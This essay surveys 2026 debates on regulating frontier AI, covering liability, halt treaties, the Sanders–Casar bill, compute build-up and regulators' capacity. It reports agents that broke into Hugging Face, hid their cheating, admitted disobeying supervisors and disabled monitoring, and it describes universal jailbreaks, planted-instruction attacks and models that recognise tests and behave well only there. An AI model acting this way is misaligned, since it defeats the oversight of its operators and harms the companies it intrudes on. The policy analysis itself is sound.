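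They also claimed to have correctly predicted that dangerous behaviour would become visible gradually, since the agents were caught while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They wrote that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that these methods will not be enough for more capable agents without further investment. They now want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies organise their safety work.

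In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November essay in Breakthrough Journal, two writers on environmental policy who disclaim any expertise in AI argue that talk of extinction distracts from the catastrophic risks they expect AI to create, mostly through human misuse. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The writers attribute the attack to ordinary training, which had rewarded undetected cheating, and to the test conditions: OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards, and the agents faced impossible tasks in a badly secured environment. They compare such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults.

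Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher quoted earlier, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the same attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, it mainly lacked an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The test-flight comparison is weak on one point, because the attack involved breaking into another company's computers and a failed test flight normally involves no such intrusion. But the two sides disagree about whether future agents will acquire the missing ambition, and a single incident cannot settle that.

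### The costs of restriction

Restrictions on AI can also cause deaths by delaying new drugs, though nobody can identify the victims. If a restriction delays a drug until 2033, reports on AI safety will not count a patient who dies in 2031 for lack of it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this case against the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. It also warns that China would not stop.

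The bill's broad definition of "superintelligence" helps ITIF's case. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This is far wider than the usual meaning, and an official could plausibly apply it to a very good general-purpose assistant.

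Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* gives examples of the benefits at stake. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cut the time for a prediction from years to hours and the cost of early drug discovery by 30% to 70%. Another system helps doctors outline a tumour in a minute or two, while an unassisted radiologist needs at least half an hour. Both are specialised tools that come nowhere near the bill's definition of superintelligence. They are good evidence against rules that cover all AI, but much weaker evidence against rules for a few frontier models. Opponents of the narrower rules have to show that general systems will produce cures that specialised ones cannot, or produce them much sooner.

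Restrictions could also weaken defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google used language models to find flaws in widely used software. If every lawful model refused such work, criminals could still train their own models to do it. A licensing system could partly address this by allowing trusted defenders access first.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, believes that experiments reduce risk as well as increase benefits. *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025) proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules, and legal protection for those that experiment in good faith. Congress would also promote the use of AI, much as it once brought electricity to the countryside, and companies would share what they learned. Frazier says that such a system must tolerate errors that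 are "small and diverse". This is a sensible way to improve a tutoring program or a tool for reading X-rays, but it does not help with an error large enough to end the experiment, which is the kind of error that the dispute about existential risk concerns.

### Rules written too early

A law has to define what it regulates, and the definition may become outdated as the technology changes. Frazier criticises California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act for rigid thresholds that he expects to have this problem. A definition can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that label a whole field, such as insurance, "high-risk". Insurers use AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms, and only deciding claims deserves much scrutiny.

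*Rules for Robots*, an earlier paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, recommends that regulators first show that a problem exists, then define the outcome they want, list the possible remedies and rank them. It describes skipping these steps as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase taken from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. This approach suits problems such as biased hiring software, where officials can study past cases. They have no past cases of human extinction to study, and the paper accepts that existential risks may need special and more aggressive treatment once someone shows that the danger is large enough.

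Lawmakers who wait may still regulate the wrong thing. Before 2026, the advice to regulate how people use AI and leave development mostly alone seemed reasonable, but a law based on it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that officials can revise, and that expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, would address more of this objection than having no rule.

Early rules may also favour large companies. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Exemptions for smaller companies, such as the one in SB 53, reduce this problem, but large companies may also influence the rules. If everyone therefore comes to depend on two or three models, a flaw in one of them will affect hospitals, banks and ministries at once, as worms written for Microsoft Windows did in the 2000s.

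### Acting on a disputed probability

The usual argument for acting before the evidence is complete is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm that might be serious or irreversible. This version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while stronger versions forbid an activity until someone proves it safe.

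In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. Inaction also carries risks, so the principle forbids every option, including the one it seems to recommend. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but without AI we might lack a vaccine against a natural one, an example that Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* uses against a ban. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by considering only one of the two dangers.

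A narrower argument avoids this defect. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should develop a wilderness. If it waits, it can still develop the land next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness after developing it. If the government may learn something by waiting, then waiting has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The argument requires that one choice be harder to reverse than the other, and that we can learn something relevant by waiting.

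Suppose again that a system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, this time because its design is either fatal or safe and nobody can yet tell which. If it is safe, it will prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the total. The expected loss from a two-year delay is therefore 99% of 20 million lives, or 19.8 million. Researchers use the two years to look for the flaw, and if they find it, nobody builds the system.

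| Chance that the design is fatal | Chance that research exposes a fatal design | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Expected lives lost by waiting | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 40 million | 19.8 million | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | 19.8 million | No |
| 0.1% | 50% | 4 million | 20 million | No |

In the first case, waiting is better even for someone who would rather build the system today than never have it. The argument requires a fair chance that research will expose a fatal design, but no special dread of extinction. At a 1% risk, that chance must be at least about one in four. If the chance is even, delay is better whenever the risk is above roughly 0.5%. A government would then not need to know whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because delay would be justified at both.

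If research can resolve a speculative risk, the case for going ahead at once is weaker, because that research makes waiting worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so a halt would also stop much of the learning. Amodei made a related point when he said that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. The case for delay depends on how much safety research it would produce, and whether researchers could do that research on existing models.

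The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds the system during the delay and that the government lifts the restriction on time, and opponents doubt both assumptions. If a two-year delay became a twenty-year one, the expected loss would be 198 million lives, and at a 1% risk even certain detection would not make up for it. Counting future generations would instead favor delay, because the loss from a catastrophe could then be so large that almost any probability of one would justify almost any delay. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to distrust such calculations.

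Estimates of lives saved do not refute the argument about legitimacy, because a policy can save lives on average and still restrict people unfairly. But if reasonable people may refuse a restriction because they reject the forecast behind it, other reasonable people may also refuse to run a risk because they reject a company's assurance that it is negligible.

### How the position became American policy

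On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

Frazier welcomed the order but wanted Congress to take over. He argued that California was in effect governing 300 million Americans who had not consented to its laws, and that Congress should stop states from treating even the smallest possibility of existential disaster as grounds for extreme precaution.

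The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to pre-empt state laws, which the order could not do. The administration's call for a national law had already led Senator Marsha Blackburn to release a 291-page draft, according to Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft soon met resistance. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and that Republican leaders were sceptical too.

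The administration's policy differs from what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They support transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and complained in May that Washington had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps favour. Trump relies more on the drawbacks of restriction and on rivalry with China. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump called the industry's warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

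By November his tone was milder. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", VOA reported. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A president who holds both views would probably veto a licensing law but might sign a law that required only audits and incident reports.

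## Proposals to halt development

Licences and audits depend on a regulator being able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. People who want to halt development think nobody can yet do this for superintelligence, so they would forbid building it until somebody can.

### The argument for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the case for a halt and a draft treaty to carry it out. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The case for a halt does not need such certainty. It runs roughly as follows:

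1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.
2. If such a system escapes control, people may not get a second chance.
3. Unless someone stops them, companies will build one before researchers solve the problem.
4. Ordinary regulation permits what it supervises, and regulators do not know how to make the system safe either.
5. The benefits of building it soon do not justify the risk.
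6. Therefore development must stop until someone has shown that it is safe.

Scher and colleagues cite companies' failure to solve easier problems as evidence that the safety problem is unsolved. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

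Opponents of a halt reject different steps in the argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first failure would be final, because they expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while systems are still too weak to do much harm. Supporters of licensing reply that regulating development need not mean permitting it, since a regulator can refuse permission. ITIF disputes the claim that the benefits do not justify the risk.

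AI companies answer that AI systems could do much of the safety research, so a short pause at the right moment might be enough. Anthropic has a team working towards automating this research, and OpenAI had a similar team but disbanded it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones pose the danger that the research is supposed to remove. The plan also works only if these systems already share human aims or people can get useful work out of systems that don't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, though nobody has yet built the systems they are judging.

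They also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. If a company has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, the authorities must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive surveillance. While governments wait, more chips also spread around the world and become harder to find.

Campaigners' demands have become stricter over time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed on how to build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Because the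 prohibition depends on these conditions rather than a fixed period, it could last for decades.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries would join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

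Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach this limit in about three hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations, so it would be illegal to train an equally capable model from scratch by the same methods. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

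For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to give officials access to its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

Governments would then have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them under supervision. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed within the chip limit would struggle to exceed the training limit.

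The research restrictions are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without them. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits, and eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

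The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities and on the design of better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work members had to monitor and which they had to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

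American law provides a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private researcher, produces it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A similar ban on machine-learning papers would affect many more people, although Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do the relevant research.

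An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to every important decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore block a new restriction or prevent the halt from ending.

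Much of the draft guards against a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. The council would have to approve every transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members, after considering whether the recipient might leave. The rules for outsiders also discourage withdrawal, because only members could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that left would lose its right to those chips, though it would be harder to take them away from China or the United States than from other countries.

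The halt is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious development project is in place under global monitoring.

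These conditions are open to dispute. A research field could have an excellent record with weak systems and still fail with a superintelligent one, which is the case that matters. Governments might also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and each would give someone another reason to prolong the halt.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, and end the American lead. They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

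### Plan A: slow down, then pause

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposes slowing the development of superintelligence rather than stopping it immediately. *AI 2040: Plan A* presents its story as a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They regulate AI jointly and raise a ceiling on its capabilities in stages, then pause development from 2035 to 2040.

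Most of the progress in Plan A comes from additional chips, while the governments try to suppress improvements in algorithms. One practical advantage is that a rival can count data centres more easily than ideas. Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, also differs from the MIRI draft on secrecy. He wants the research ideas themselves to be public.

A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this openness could defeat the plan. If researchers can publish freely, one of them may find an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The critic proposed security clearances, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and the permanent presence of Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones.

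One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that shared secrecy could be unstable too. If both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run many superintelligent systems without the other noticing.

The discussion also produced an alternative called Plan A*, in which governments restrict the supply of chips but let work on algorithms continue. Its proponent thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. *AI 2040* includes a "Plan S", which resembles the MIRI approach and aims for a delay of more than 25 years, and calls it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". MIRI and *AI 2040* are therefore closer than their plans suggest, and they disagree partly about how long any treaty would hold. According to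 another participant, *AI 2040* expects the Plan A treaty to collapse eventually, so it aims to slow development only as far as this helps safety research get ahead.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to act before a treaty exists. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

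The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on other "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head would sit in the cabinet, had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and need approval before public deployment, so the pause would turn into a licensing system. The summary from Sanders and Casar gives no compute threshold for "advanced" AI, so it is hard to tell how many developers would have to stop.

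A person who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, which it has since weakened.

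Some employees of AI companies support the bill. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

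The pause would end once the new department issued its rules, whether or not researchers had made any progress on safety. In practice, its length would depend on the president who chose the department's head. A president who opposed the pause could end it quickly by issuing weak rules, while one who favoured it could leave the rules unfinished for years. The ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, so it would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if scientists agreed on a safe design.

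The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this. Sanders answers by citing Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not disarm first, so the example supports an agreement with China more than a pause without one.

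According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both houses of Congress in November. President Trump, who could veto the bill, has said "we will only encourage superintelligence".

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Worldwide: large training runs, chips and research | Joint American and Chinese regulation | United States |
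| Trigger | Fixed amounts of computation | A ceiling on capability, raised in stages | Superintelligence, listed dangerous abilities and "advanced" AI |
| Duration | Possibly decades | Superintelligence delayed to 2040, with a pause from 2035 | Ban permanent, pause temporary |
| Exit condition | Proven safety methods, expert agreement and controls on misuse | Safety research gets ahead of capability | New department has issued its rules; none for the ban |
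| Authority | Council of the United States and China | The two governments | New federal department |

### Whether the ban already covers existing systems

A ban on superintelligence should not cover current AI assistants, but Sanders and Casar's bill may. They first defined superintelligence to include AI that only matched human performance. By 23 September they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This partly answers the objection that the ban is too broad.

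The new wording still leaves unclear which humans an AI system should be compared with. A frontier model can write better software, answer more legal questions and use more languages than the average adult. A prosecutor could argue that the ban already applies if the average adult is the standard, but that argument is much weaker if the standard is the best specialist in each field. This ambiguity is serious for a crime that carries 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not make clear what they forbid.

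A separate clause, reported by Roll Call, makes the problem worse by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Existing systems already have some of these abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Several companies have also been unable to rule out that their models would help novices make weapons.

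The sponsors can reply that they intend to stop these systems. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could repair its model instead of destroying it. But nobody yet knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a capable general-purpose model, so requiring a company to repair such a model might amount to banning it.

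Scher and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty. They define superintelligence narrowly, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove in court that an unbuilt system would have this ability, so their draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed a set number of operations. But such a rule catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones trained with fewer operations. Sanders and Casar could adopt a similar limit for the pause and keep the broader definition as a guide for the new department.

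### What builds up during a pause

A halt may also create a risk when it ends, because chips can accumulate and algorithms can improve in the meantime. Suppose that during a five-year halt, the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Developers would end up with 32 times as many chips and need only 1/243 of the computation for the same result. The next system could then use the equivalent of almost 7,800 times as much computation as the last one before the halt.

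After a halt, companies competing to be first might make all at once the progress that would otherwise have come in steps. People would then lose the chance to study each new system before building the next. This risk grows with the length of the halt.

The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers:

| During a five-year halt | More chips | Better algorithms | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
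| Chips and research both continue | 32 times | 243 times | About 7,800 times |
| Research stops | 32 times | None | 32 times |
| Chip production only replaces old chips | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| Research stops and production only replaces old chips | None | None | None |

The table probably exaggerates the effect of research, because researchers often need large experiments to find better algorithms. A participant in the discussion of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a ban on large training runs removed 90% of the yearly growth, algorithms would improve by less than a factor of two in five years. But a single unusual discovery can have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

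The MIRI draft addresses both causes of the jump. It would restrict research and let the Executive Council limit annual chip production to replacing ageing chips and modestly expanding the stock. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a strict limit would soon stop the stock from growing. However, the limit is optional and needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and each would face pressure from its own chip industry.

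Plan A is more vulnerable to algorithmic breakthroughs because it would let the stock of chips grow while governments hold back algorithms. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion realised that a single breakthrough would then have a much greater effect than usual, since somebody could run the new algorithm on an enormous number of chips. But the plan's rising limit on AI capabilities would give researchers until 2035 to study increasingly capable systems, whereas a complete halt would leave them with old ones.

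The sponsors' summary of the American bill mentions no limit on buying chips during the pause. Companies would still need chips to serve existing customers and could prepare for the end of the pause. Requiring approval before deployment might prevent a sudden public release, but it would come too late if the dangerous step were a training run or a company's internal use of a new model. The department would have to use its review of development plans to limit how far each new system could advance beyond the last.

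Stored chips are also dangerous if a halt fails early. A government that abandoned the MIRI agreement could resume training in its declared data centres and might finish before others could react. Scher and colleagues estimate that a government would need a decade or more to rebuild if members had scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer to keep the chips, because people could go on using existing AI and because they expect monitoring and a firm response to deter cheating.

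The proposed exit condition would help if the halt ended as planned, because a single monitored project could raise the limits gradually while competing companies waited. But both governments would have to agree on when to start. If one suspected that a secret project was close to success, it would have to choose between trusting the agreement and racing to build superintelligence itself.

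## Whether regulators can know enough, act in time and stay independent

Licences, emergency orders and treaties all require an official to make decisions about a system that someone else built. The official may not understand the system, may act too late, or may side with the company. Sceptics expect all three failures, and events in 2026 partly support their view.

### What public testers can find out

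The UK AI Security Institute is probably the most capable public tester of frontier models. It has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined with a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that works across a range of forbidden subjects. They also found that safeguards were improving. A jailbreak for biological questions took them about ten minutes to find in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

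However, no law entitles the institute to see a model. Companies choose which models to share, how early, and whether testers may examine the internals or only type in questions.

The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and a small fraction of what it costs to develop one leading model. The government hired and fired a director within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of the parent agency took over temporarily. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations.

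The centre has done useful work when it has had access to AI systems. In 2025 its testers found two unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre also found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. It needed no permission for that test, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. By May 2026 the centre had begun to sign voluntary agreements with developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the National Law Review. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure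 advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Testing a model just before its release is often too late, because by then the company's staff may have used it for months, and it may have had access to the company's servers and monitoring software. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, notes that the models behind the July attack included an internal prototype, so a test before its release would have come after the attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California receives regular assessments of the risks of internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, but the developers write them.

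Tests can also mislead because the model recognises them. Models can learn to do this without being programmed to, since the text they learn from includes published tests and discussions of them. Invented situations also tend to look artificial, with tidy files and an early chance to misbehave. If developers penalise bad behaviour mainly in such situations, the model may learn to behave well only there. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time. People scored 92%, but newer models may have caught up.

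If a model sabotages 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see sabotage in only 1% of their tests and underestimate the problem tenfold. Researchers who can examine a model's internals can partly correct for this by suppressing the signals that correspond to "this is a test", but a public tester who can only type in questions cannot. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in one of its models in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

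Defenders of regulation can argue that officials need not know as much as the company. Under a licensing rule, the company must produce the evidence, and officials need only enough skill to find its flaws. With today's methods, they could make a competent case for refusing a licence but would find approval much harder to justify, because a single jailbreak may be grounds for refusal, while passing every test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Officials could also rely less on companies' results by running their own tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the European Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models.

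### The pace of law and the pace of AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models five years and four months later.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | OpenAI's leading public model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | GPT-4 |
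| August 2024 | Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | o3, with GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for "high-risk" uses begin | Unknown |

The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The last row shows that the high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, were postponed from their original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

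American states have moved faster, but some of their legislators doubt that they can keep up. After the attack on Hugging Face, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked AI companies to negotiate a joint, independently verified limit on their pace. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action", as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

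The best argument that regulators can act in time is that a legislature does not need to pass a new law for each model. The AI Act sets general duties, and officials can revise the code of practice that explains them. Once a law is in force, regulators can use it within days. The Commission sent its first formal questions within a month of gaining its powers.

### What regulators have enforced so far

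Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's questions to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Others, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, and it may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

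On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Eight weeks later, on 6 November, the Commission was still collecting information, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had filed reports but she lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

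The Commission may also face a legal fight. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in these cases. OpenAI notified European officials of the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable under the act but warns that future ones may not be.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the group said OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied a breach. It said the framework required those protections only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. It is hard for a regulator to enforce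 a safety framework if the company that wrote it also decides what it means.

State officials later said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

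California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users.

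Regulators have therefore acted within months, but only after the harm was done, and they depended on others to tell them about it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into.

### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry it regulates. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company has reason to spend up to $100 million fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon defending a $10 benefit.

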